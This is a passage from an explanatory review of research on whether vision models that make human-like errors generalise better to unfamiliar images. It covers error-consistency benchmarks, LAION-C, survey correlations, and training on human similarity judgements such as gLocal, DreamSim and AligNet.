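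On the 2021 benchmark, people's average error consistency with one another was 0.43. No model came close to that level of consistency with people. CLIP was highest at 0.28, and ResNet-50 reached 0.21. Ranking the models by accuracy gives a different order from ranking them by error consistency with people. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, reached only 0.17, while the most heavily adversarially trained network reached 0.24 with an accuracy of just 50%.

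The models agreed with each other much more than with people. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older network with a different design, had an error consistency of 0.74. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. If so, changing the training pictures should lower consistency more than changing the design does. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted version of ImageNet. The consistency between these two was 0.44 on sketches and 0.10 on edge drawings. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had a consistency of 0.68 on edge drawings. The prediction held on all five datasets where they tested it, though only narrowly for silhouettes (0.67 against 0.71).

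On the five datasets where people outperformed the models, more accurate models made more human-like errors, and the relation was almost perfect. On the other 12 datasets, it disappeared. A model catching up with people has to start recognizing pictures that people already recognize, which raises agreement. Once it has overtaken them, further gains come from pictures that people get wrong.

CLIP may have scored high because it learned from captions written by people, which could have given it a more human view of what pictures show. To test part of this idea, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels. The new network was no more robust than an ordinary one, and its errors were not much more human-like. Training on CLIP's labels is therefore not enough to reproduce its advantage, which fits the finding by Fang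 and colleagues that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the variety of its training images. However, a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the datasets, so network design matters too.

### LAION-C and models trained on web images

Models trained on web images have probably seen some of the 2021 alterations, such as greyscale and low contrast, but are less likely to have seen the six artificial distortions of LAION-C. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories, and tested 58 vision models. They also tested 19 people, who did 11,400 trials in total. The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. For models, it shows the highest score among those the paper lists individually.

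| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another small picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent vertical strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares much lighter or darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
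| Geometric shapes | Covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers it with up to 1,200 patches from other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Each person saw 300 pictures with one distortion and 300 with another, so only about six people saw any given distortion. A score based on 300 pictures has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, which makes the first three rows close to ties. In the other three, the best model's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Averaged over all six distortions, a large transformer called EVA-G scored 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 19.9% for ResNet-50.

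Participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and another two seconds to answer, so a short viewing time can't explain these results. People's one clear advantage was at the greatest strength of the vertical lines, where the best person beat every model.

Li and colleagues set the distortion strengths so that either people or a mid-sized transformer could only guess at the highest level. Some of the pictures might therefore no longer contain enough information for anyone to classify them. To check, they fine-tuned a large transformer on more than 336,000 training pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures, which shows that the information was still there. However, fine-tuning on the same distortions defeats the purpose of an OOD test, so it should not be used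 to claim robustness.

A picture can be solvable even when the object in it is barely visible. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models that still answer correctly use bits of background showing between the stickers. This would be a shortcut, like recognizing a hare by the grass around it.

Error consistency (κ) between models and people on LAION-C ranged from about 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models on the 2021 benchmark. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. However, only one person saw each distorted picture, so we can't tell how consistent people are with each other on LAION-C, or how far below that human ceiling a κ of 0.4 is.

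Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that accept pictures and text. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both a little above the average person. Both models date from 2024 and their developers have replaced them several times since, so these scores are not a guide to how current systems perform.

### Grading distortions by how hard people find them

Averages over many distortions can mislead because the strengths of different distortions aren't comparable. For example, no amount of blur is obviously equivalent to a 90-degree rotation. An average may therefore combine a distortion that barely affects people with one that leaves them guessing.

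Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the model-vs-human data on a common scale based on human difficulty. They measure how far each condition, meaning one distortion at one strength, lowers human accuracy:

Δ = (mean score on distorted pictures − mean score on undistorted pictures) ÷ standard deviation on undistorted pictures

This is a standard statistic called Glass's delta. The scores are logits, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for an accuracy of p, which spread out values close to 100%. Suppose people's mean scores are 2.94 on undistorted pictures and 0.85 on blurred ones, which correspond to accuracies of 95% and 70%. If the standard deviation of their scores on undistorted pictures is 0.5, then Δ = (0.85 − 2.94) ÷ 0.5 ≈ −4.2. The divisor is always the standard deviation on undistorted pictures, so the changes caused by different distortions are measured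 in the same unit.

A statistical clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups by difficulty:

- The reference group contains undistorted pictures and distortions that people hardly notice.
- Near-OOD conditions lower human accuracy moderately.
- Far-OOD conditions lower it a great deal, but people can still recognise some of the pictures.
- Extreme-OOD conditions reduce people to guessing.

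Xu and colleagues also found that the categories people confused under each condition depended more on difficulty than on the type of distortion. In the extreme group, people hardly agree even with each other, so Xu and colleagues exclude it when comparing people with models. The 2021 benchmark had already excluded conditions in which people scored below 20%.

The agreement score averages error consistency and the rate at which two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Each model's agreement with people is then divided by people's agreement with each other under the same condition. A model with an agreement of 0.2 where people reach 0.4 would get a ratio of 0.5.

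The ranking of model types changed with difficulty. In near-OOD conditions, convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers. In far-OOD conditions the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. Models trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, ranked high in both conditions. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

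Whether one type of model is "more human-like" than another can therefore depend on how strong the test distortions were. It is less clear that network design causes the difference, because the model types also differ in training data, and Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from training. Each distortion condition also had only four participants, and the far-OOD group is the least sharply defined.

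### People have no training set

People have no training set that an experimenter could inspect, so it is unclear which images are unfamiliar to them. Most people have seen fog, twilight, cartoons and dirty windows over a lifetime of visual experience. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by defining unfamiliarity for people as difficulty, but an image can be difficult without being unfamiliar. A very dark photograph is hard to recognise even though everyone has been in a dark room, and someone may recognise a teapot made of moss at once without having seen one before.

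In 2021, sketches and silhouettes were among the few datasets on which people beat the best models. Some of this advantage may come from experience rather than a better way of generalising, because people see drawings from early childhood and ImageNet contains almost none. The artificial distortions in LAION-C are probably new to both people and models, and people have little or no advantage over the best models on these images.

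### Unequal test conditions

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how an uneven test can create a difference between people and models. An earlier experiment had cropped photographs step by step until people could no longer recognise the object. The share of people who named the object fell sharply, by 0.71 on average, between the smallest crop they could recognise and the next one down. For computer vision models, the fall on the same crops was only 0.14, and the experimenters concluded that human vision uses features that models lack.

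But people's answers had determined where the crops stopped. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network choosing the crops, shrinking each picture until the network failed to recognize it. The network's confidence in the right answer then fell by 0.99 in a single step. People and the network both have a sharp limit, but at different crops. Funke and colleagues tested only one network, which was specially designed to see small patches, but one counterexample is enough to undermine the original conclusion.

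The same problem can arise wherever experimenters choose pictures with one observer in mind. For instance, ImageNet-A would give an unfair comparison of ResNet-50 with people, because it includes only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified.

Forced-choice experiments also differ from ordinary vision because people outside the laboratory can decline to answer. For *VisAlign*, a test set of ten kinds of mammal, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) collected 134 answers for each cropped or corrupted picture and let people abstain. The correct output for such a picture is the distribution of these answers, for example 60% "zebra" and 40% "can't tell". In a forced choice, people who can't tell have to guess, which makes human errors look more random than they are. Guessing lowers both the agreement between people and the agreement that any model can reach with them.

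### Blurring the input makes models look more human

Researchers often attribute a model's human-like errors to how it learned. Google's image generator Imagen, which can be adapted to classify pictures, held the record on the model-vs-human benchmark, with an error consistency of 0.31 and a shape bias of 0.99. In 2023 Jaini, Clark and Geirhos suggested that learning to generate pictures, or the noise used in that training, might explain these results. Their suggestion had implications for neuroscience, because some theories hold that the brain also recognises things by generating predictions of what it will see.

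Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler possible explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, while other models receive 224 × 224. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine detail and keeping coarse structure. They took OpenCLIP, an openly available CLIP-type model that does not generate pictures, and removed detail from the test pictures without training the model further.

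| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, ordinary pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's, and a moderate blur raised it to halfway between Imagen's and the human level. Blur had a similar effect on almost all the other models tested, but error consistency fell again when the blur was too strong. These results remove the reason for thinking that generative training is needed, though they don't prove that it contributes nothing, since the experiment changed OpenCLIP's input and not Imagen's.

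Wolff and colleagues' explanation is that the human eye's optics and the first stages of neural processing weaken fine detail, more so when a picture appears only briefly, whereas a model normally receives every pixel. To test this, they filtered the pictures with a curve of human sensitivity to detail at 200 milliseconds, derived from measurements published in 1979, and got an error consistency of 0.365. This is stronger evidence than the result for blur, because they had picked the best amount of blur using the benchmark itself.

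This result suggests that training meant to make models more human-like, including training on blurred pictures, may raise error consistency or shape bias only because the model ends up using less fine detail. A fair test would compare the trained model with an ordinary model that receives blurred input. In the table, alignment and robustness also moved in opposite directions, as blur made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like but lowered its accuracy on altered pictures by six points.

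### What equal accuracy can show

The loss of accuracy was partly unavoidable. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest error consistency possible on the benchmark at each level of accuracy. This limit peaks at 0.674, when accuracy is 67%, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that makes no errors cannot share any with people. A model that outperforms people will score as less human-like for this reason alone, so a fall in error consistency at the top of the ranking is not in itself a sign of a problem.

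Equal accuracy also doesn't show that a model solves a task as a person would. Funke and colleagues asked people and a ResNet-50 whether a picture contained a closed outline among several short distracting lines. People were right 88% of the time and the fine-tuned network 99.95%. To people, the task seems to require following a line all the way round. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness. A second network, which could only use patches of 33 × 33 pixels and so could not follow a whole outline, still reached nearly 90%. A flaw in the pictures made this possible. None of the distracting lines was shorter than 32 pixels, so a loose end on a very short line usually meant that the main outline was open.

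Matching people on a set of distortions shows only that a model can do about as well as they do on those distortions under the same test conditions. If the distortions were also absent from its training data, as those of LAION-C probably were, the match is real evidence of OOD robustness. People are no longer always more robust than models to distortions in photographs of everyday objects. But a matching score is little evidence that the model can handle a change that removes the cue it was using, such as background between stickers or short loose ends. Testing for this requires varying the suspected cue.

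Differences between human and model errors can even be useful when a person checks the model's answers, because they leave fewer mistakes that neither can catch. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 80% and 70% and a κ of 0.34, the person and the model are both wrong on 12.5% of the pictures. At a κ of 0.74, the highest possible at these accuracies, they would both be wrong on 20%.

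## Theory and surveys on whether human-like models are more robust

People and models can do equally well on unfamiliar images while relying on different features, so it is not obvious that a more human-like model would be more robust. There are theoretical arguments on both sides, and several surveys have compared many existing models to see whether alignment and robustness are correlated.

### Why human-like features might help

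The main argument that human-like models are more robust is that people assign the labels. A painting of a bus is labelled "bus" because people see a bus in it. The features they use must therefore still predict the label, even though the colours and textures have changed. A model that used the same features should keep its accuracy. Other cues, such as the road under the bus, may stop predicting the label.

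Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound that helps make this argument precise. It applies to any classifier h from a set H of possible classifiers:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S stands for the training conditions, T for the new conditions, and ε for the error rate. The term d measures how much the two sets of images differ for the classifiers in H. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on the training images and how often it disagrees on the new ones. λ is the lowest sum of errors on the two sets that any single classifier in H can reach.

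A model's error in new conditions is at most the sum of its error in familiar conditions, a term that grows with the difference between the two sets of images, and a term that is large when no single rule works in both conditions.

Alignment with people could reduce λ. In the earlier cat-and-elephant example, texture gave the correct label for 95% of the training images and 50% of the new ones, while shape gave it for 90% of both. If a model's representation contains only texture, the best single rule's errors on the two sets add up to a λ of 5% + 50% = 55%. If it contains only shape, λ is 10% + 10% = 20%. If each texture and each shape is also as common in the new images as in the old, d is zero, and the bound on the new error is 5% + 55% = 60% for texture and 10% + 20% = 30% for shape. The actual errors on the new images are 50% for texture and 10% for shape.

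A classifier that uses only texture can't distinguish the new images in this example from the old ones, yet its accuracy drops sharply. Developers can't calculate λ without labelled images from the new conditions, so they usually have to assume it is small. People can label both sets accurately, which is some reason to think that a representation like theirs would have a small λ.

Alignment could also reduce d if it moved a model's vector for the foggy bus closer to its vector for the clear one. But lowering an upper bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error. The usual alignment measures don't estimate either term. Most use ordinary photographs, which can't show whether a model and a person still rely on the same features in fog.

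### Reasons to doubt the benefit

Human vision evolved to meet human needs and is not the best system for every visual task. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of an organism's Umwelt, the part of the world that it can perceive and that matters to it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, because processing the whole scene in that much detail would take a brain about ten times larger. Computer vision models have different limits, so copying human vision could make them discard useful information.

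Bosch and colleagues argue that systems become alike only to the extent that they share constraints, such as sensors, goals and data. A network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to find tumours use different features, and neither represents reality better. This argument opposes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that all sufficiently capable systems converge on a single accurate representation of the world. If that hypothesis is right, a model that differs from people probably has something wrong with it, at least where people see well.

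Their evidence is that differences between species, between individuals, and between people and models are systematic, whereas differences caused by failed convergence should look more like random noise. This is a good reason to doubt that every difference is a defect, but it doesn't show that any particular difference between models and people is useful. Models' preference for texture, for example, is systematic and can do harm.

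The case for human-like features is strongest when people define the task and can do it by eye, as with everyday objects. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives protein folding, drug design and social network analysis as areas where a model should match the laws of the system it models rather than human representations. The same could apply to some images, such as medical scans labeled from laboratory tests, where the most useful signal might be one that no doctor can see.

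### A predicted U-shape

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also developed a mathematical argument about few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new class from a few labelled examples. They treat it as communication between a human teacher and a student model. Both know a set of familiar objects, but only the teacher sees the new one. The teacher answers questions such as "Is it more like the horse than the car?", and the student uses each answer to rule out part of its own representation space.

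If the student arranges objects differently, some of the answers will mislead it. Let ε now be the share of such questions on which the teacher's and student's representations disagree. Each answer is one bit of information, and it arrives reversed with probability ε. A standard result in information theory gives the amount of useful information per answer:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

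The number of answers needed is proportional to 1/C. With perfect agreement, C is 1. At ε = 0.1, C is about 0.53, so the student needs 1.9 times as many answers. At ε = 0.3, C is about 0.12, and it needs 8.4 times as many. At ε = 0.5, the answers carry no information. But at ε = 0.9, C is back to about 0.53, because a student that knows most answers are reversed can flip them. Few-shot learning should therefore be best at very high and very low alignment and worst in between, which gives a U-shaped curve.

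The low-alignment side of the U is less convincing. A model whose similarities were unrelated to human ones would have an ε of about 0.5. To reach 0.9, its similarities would have to disagree with human ones systematically, and it would also need a way to detect that disagreement.

In a supplement, Sucholutsky and Griffiths extend the argument to distribution shift, though they call this analysis preliminary. They assume that the shift leaves the teacher's classes unchanged, so the analysis takes human robustness as given and addresses how much of it a student would share.

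### The test on 491 models

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They used three measures of alignment. Two are based on correlations between human and model similarities, and the third on agreement about which of two objects is closer to a third object. The table uses one of the correlation measures and shows average accuracy on three sets of unusual images. One of these sets, ImageNet-Sketch, contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes.

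| Models | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most aligned | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Five closest to average alignment | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Five least aligned | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The predicted U-shaped pattern appeared with all three measures, though the gaps were smaller with the other two. But each row averages only five models, and the figures don't adjust for those models' accuracy on ordinary images. Across all 491 models, ImageNet accuracy alone correlated with accuracy on the three sets at 0.81 to 0.86.

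Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore also calculated correlations that correct for ImageNet accuracy. These were much weaker, at 0.15 to 0.24 for the three sets, which means that alignment explained less than 6% of the remaining variation. The calculation squares each model's distance from average alignment, so a model two standard deviations below the average gets the same score as one two standard deviations above it. The positive correlations support a U-shaped relationship, but they do not show that more alignment is better.

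The results also match the theory less closely than they appear to. In the theory, the U is lowest at 50% agreement, but in the test it is lowest at the average for the models tested, which may not be 50%. The low-alignment side of the U may partly reflect a few types of model. Nearly all the BEiT models, a family of vision transformers, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, but many things other than low alignment could explain why they learned well.

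Alignment was a better predictor of few-shot learning. For small photographs of everyday objects, it explained about 20% of the variation when models saw one example per class. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images that people had judged. This matters for OOD robustness, which by definition concerns images unlike the training images.

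Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The claim that it isn't necessary is well supported, because some poorly aligned models did well. "Sufficient" is too strong, because a comparison of existing models can't show how making a given model more aligned would affect its robustness.

### Alignment and adversarial attacks

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks from the Brain-Score collection. The benchmarks include brain and behaviour measures, as well as "engineering" benchmarks, which test performance on tasks such as recognising low-contrast pictures and so do not strictly measure alignment.

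Hoak and colleagues then attacked every model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods for computing image changes that cause errors. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. These changes are easier to resist than those in most such tests. They chose them because stronger attacks would have pushed many models' accuracy towards zero and hidden the differences between models.

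Average benchmark scores predicted resistance to these attacks poorly. The brain benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variation between models, and the behavioural ones at most 7.1%, with a statistically significant result only for the weakest attack. The engineering benchmarks explained the most, up to 27%. Scores on many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness to the two stronger attacks.

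A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. Some measure how well a model predicts the responses of early visual areas to natural textures. Others use cue-conflict images and give a higher score for classifying by shape rather than texture. Hoak and colleagues describe all of these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture, which is confusing, because a model with a strong preference for texture would score badly on the cue-conflict ones.

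Chance and adversarial training could explain some of these stronger results. With 106 benchmarks, about five would pass the usual significance test by chance even if none were related to robustness. Geirhos and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks have a strong shape bias, so any such networks among the 118 would produce a correlation between shape bias and robustness even if relying on shape did nothing to stop an attack.

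Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out seven models whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack would not run on them. The survey therefore lacks some of the most deliberately brain-like models. Earlier work had reported that these models resist attacks well, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that weaker attacks had made them look more robust than they were.

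None of this tests OOD robustness. In the laboratory comparisons, more adversarial training made networks worse at handling ordinary distortions, so a trait that predicts resistance to attacks might be unrelated, or even negatively related, to performance on foggy images.

### Brain activity, image quality and interpretable features

Three more recent surveys examine what else correlates with human alignment. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of people looking at thousands of natural scenes. For each small volume of brain tissue, they fitted a formula that predicts its activity from a model's vectors, then tested the formula on new images. Models that predicted brain activity better also tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy and to be more similar to the most accurate model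 in the survey.

Yu and colleagues link all three properties to the local dimension of the representation, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors of similar images vary. Models with lower local dimension did better on all three. But the survey measured generalization only as accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. More accurate models usually do better on unfamiliar images too, so the result is compatible with a link between brain alignment and OOD robustness, but Yu and colleagues didn't test for one.

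By contrast, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) found that, overall, vision transformers with higher ImageNet accuracy were less human-like on a measure based on image quality. The survey used 25 pictures with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and people had rated how visible each distortion was. A model counted as aligned if its vector for the distorted picture was further from its vector for the original when people saw a bigger difference. Larger models were less aligned, and so were those that had seen each training image more often. Stronger data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, also lowered alignment.

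This trade-off need not hurt robustness. A person can see that a photograph of a bus is blurred and still recognise the bus. A model scores better on the test if it registers the blur, but a robust classifier may do better to ignore it. Training on altered images teaches a model to ignore such changes, so a model could score worse on this test because it had become more robust. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues did not measure robustness, so this is a guess.

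Alignment might also be useful if it made models easier for people to understand, because engineers could then spot a shortcut before it caused a failure. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with six vision transformers. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each model's activity into thousands of separate features, and showed people images that strongly activated a given feature. People then clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new image, or described the feature in words.

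On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, an ordinary classifier trained with labels scored 86. The four foundation models of similar size scored lower, from 71 for DINOv2 to 79.7 for CLIP. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though it scored lowest on the task.

Models that agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, had features that were easier to interpret (correlation 0.84 on the clicking task). Neither agreement about fine visual similarities nor attention to the same parts of an image showed this relation. But a correlation across six models is fragile, and a second dataset of broad similarities gave a correlation of 0.71, which was not statistically significant. Colin and colleagues did not test robustness, so it is still unknown whether models with more interpretable features are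 more robust to unfamiliar images.

### Measures that disagree

Larger models are more human-like by one measure and less human-like by another. Ahlert and colleagues found this kind of disagreement, so a survey's conclusion about alignment and robustness can depend on which measure it uses.

Measured alignment also depends on the test images. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that shape and texture usually go together in natural photographs. A model that relies on texture can therefore group animals much like a person who relies on shape, and the two will look aligned. Only images in which the cues conflict would separate them. High alignment on ordinary photographs is thus weak evidence that a model uses the features people would use after a distribution shift.

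Another problem arises when researchers adjust a model's representation to fit human data before scoring it. They often multiply the model's vectors by a matrix of fitted weights, reasonably assuming that a model might contain the right information in the wrong proportions. For a vector of 768 entries, a full matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. With that many weights to fit, quite different models can make much the same predictions.

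Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this procedure can identify the right model when the answer is known. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgements. They then used each fitted model in turn to generate artificial answers, with as much random variation as people's answers have. For each set of artificial answers, they refitted all 20 models from scratch and compared how well they predicted the answers. The model that had generated the answers should have predicted them best.

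With 4.2 million artificial judgements for fitting, the model that had produced them ranked first less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, which is closer to the size of a typical experiment, it ranked first less than half the time. The procedure does better than guessing, which would be right 5% of the time, but it is far from reliable. One version of CLIP often ranked first when another model had produced the judgements, so a high rank for it in a real comparison with people would be hard to interpret.

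Less flexible fitting, or none, made the right model easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan see this as a trade-off that researchers have to manage in each experiment, and suggest testing models on images chosen because the models' predictions for them differ.

Their results cover only odd-one-out judgements. Yu and colleagues also fitted weights to their brain data, but brain recordings are too different from these judgements to assume the same error rate. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared similarities without fitting, so their survey avoids this problem.

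### Why a correlation is weak evidence

Even if alignment could be measured perfectly, a third factor could cause both alignment and robustness. The most obvious candidate is training scale, meaning the size of the model and its training set. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, a model's number of weights correlated at 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy and at more than 0.5 with alignment to the brain. Larger training sets also raised both.

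A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that alignment and robustness correlate at 0.5 across a group of models, which looks like a substantial relation, and that each correlates at 0.7 with training scale. The partial correlation estimates what remains between alignment and robustness among models of equal scale:

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.01 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.02

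Correcting for ImageNet accuracy, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths did, only partly controls for differences in training data. Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy can have very different training data, and more varied data can improve robustness without improving ImageNet accuracy. Some of their 491 models were trained on much larger datasets than ImageNet, and pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet tended to raise both alignment and few-shot performance in their study.

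Correcting for scale can also hide a real effect. If larger training sets make models robust partly by making their representations more human-like, comparing only models of equal scale removes some of the benefit the survey was meant to detect. The correlations look the same whether scale improves robustness through alignment or alignment is only a side effect of scale. Distinguishing the two requires training the same model with and without human data while keeping everything else equal, including the amount of extra training.

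## Training models on human similarity judgements

Several research groups have trained vision models on people's judgements of which images are alike, then tested the models on other tasks. This training also exposes the models to extra images and often transfers what a stronger model has learned, so any improvement is not necessarily due to the human judgements.

### The odd-one-out task and the noise ceiling

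In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the others, which also shows the two they find most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives three examples. For a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. For lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree with each other. For a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

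The main collection of human similarity judgements is THINGS, which has 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people and covers 1,854 kinds of object, with one image of each.

No model can match every answer, because people disagree. Suppose that 60% of people pick the lemons, 25% the gazelle and 15% the telephone booth. A model that picks the lemons agrees with 60% of them, and any other choice would do worse. The average of this limit over many triplets is the noise ceiling, the best score a model can be expected to reach. For THINGS it is about 66.7%, and guessing gives 33.3%. A model that scores 62% is therefore only about 5 percentage points below the maximum.

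### From similarities to probabilities

A vision model has no built-in way to answer an odd-one-out question, so researchers compute an answer from its image vectors. They measure the similarity of two images by the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out.

Training works better with degrees of confidence than with a bare choice. A formula called the softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

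P(pair 1 is most alike) = e^s₁ ÷ (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃)

Suppose a model's similarities are 2.0 for the fox and the starfish, 0.5 for the fox and the cat, and 0 for the starfish and the cat. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.04, so the probabilities are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The model assigns a 74% probability to the cat being the odd one out and 16% to the starfish, which is the answer people usually give.

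### Fitting a linear transform

The earliest methods kept the network fixed and adjusted only how much each of its features counted towards similarity. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) gave each feature a weight, chosen to best reproduce people's similarity ratings. The unweighted features already predicted the ratings reasonably well, and the weights improved the fit.

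Later methods use a full matrix W, which can also mix features, and add a constant vector b:

x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the model's original vector for an image and x′ is the adjusted one. Fitting W and b to odd-one-out answers makes the model's choices match people's more often, but it can also make the vectors worse for other tasks. A likely reason is that most THINGS triplets show three quite different objects. Nothing in the answers rewards keeping two dog breeds apart, so the fitted matrix may shrink the differences that a dog-breed classifier needs.

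*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) introduced gLocal as a remedy. It fits the matrix to the human answers while requiring images that were close neighbours in the original representation to stay close. The human data thus rearrange the broad groups (the "global" part), while the model keeps its fine distinctions (the "local" part). Compared with a matrix fitted without this requirement, gLocal agreed slightly less with people but did better on other tasks. It improved few-shot learning and anomaly detection, where a model has to notice images that don't belong with the rest. Neither task tests OOD robustness, though anomaly detection is close to OOD detection.

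### DreamSim and a different kind of similarity

DreamSim, also from 2023, fine-tunes the vision model itself on human judgements from the NIGHTS dataset. Colin and colleagues class NIGHTS as measuring lower-level visual similarity and THINGS as measuring broad similarity in meaning. A person comparing two photographs of the same kind of scene might notice layout, pose and colour, whereas a person comparing a fox, a starfish and a cat is more likely to think about what kind of animal each is.

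According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by Sundaram and colleagues (2024) found that DreamSim's training made models better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object, and dividing an image into its parts. A model can improve at all three on familiar kinds of image and still fail on unfamiliar ones, such as images with fog.

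Rajabi and colleagues compared DreamSim with gLocal on identifying photographs from brain recordings. People looked at each photograph for a tenth of a second while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A decoder then picked which of 200 photographs the person had seen by matching the recording to the image model's vectors. It was right 20.6% of the time with DINOv2's original vectors and 41.9% of the time with the DreamSim version. For CLIP, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 42.5% with DreamSim. The gLocal versions did about as well as the originals, or slightly better.

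Rajabi and colleagues think that so short a glimpse conveys mostly shape, orientation and colour, which DreamSim's judgements capture better. If they are right, the choice of human judgements a model learns from matters a great deal. The benefit also shrank when the decoder was tested on a person whose recordings it had not seen. DINOv2 kept only a small advantage (10.2% against 9.3%), while CLIP kept more of its lead (11.4% against 7.9%).

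### How AligNet works

In November 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a much larger attempt, AligNet, in *Nature*. It aims to overcome the small number of images in THINGS. According to Lampinen and Greff, large vision models trained directly on THINGS quickly overfit to its images and lose much of what they had learned before. The *Nature* paper's supplement supports this for two models. Direct training on THINGS almost always made them less accurate at learning ImageNet's classes from one example each, and they matched human judgements less closely than the AligNet versions did.

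The teacher is a large version of SigLIP whose weights stay frozen. Most of the human answers are single choices, which don't show how much people would disagree. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model to all the answers and use it to estimate how likely people are to choose each pair in a triplet. They then fit a matrix W and a constant b so that the teacher's probabilities match these estimates. A penalty keeps W close to a matrix that scales every vector equally, which would leave each image's neighbours unchanged. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rises from 44.2% to 61.7%.

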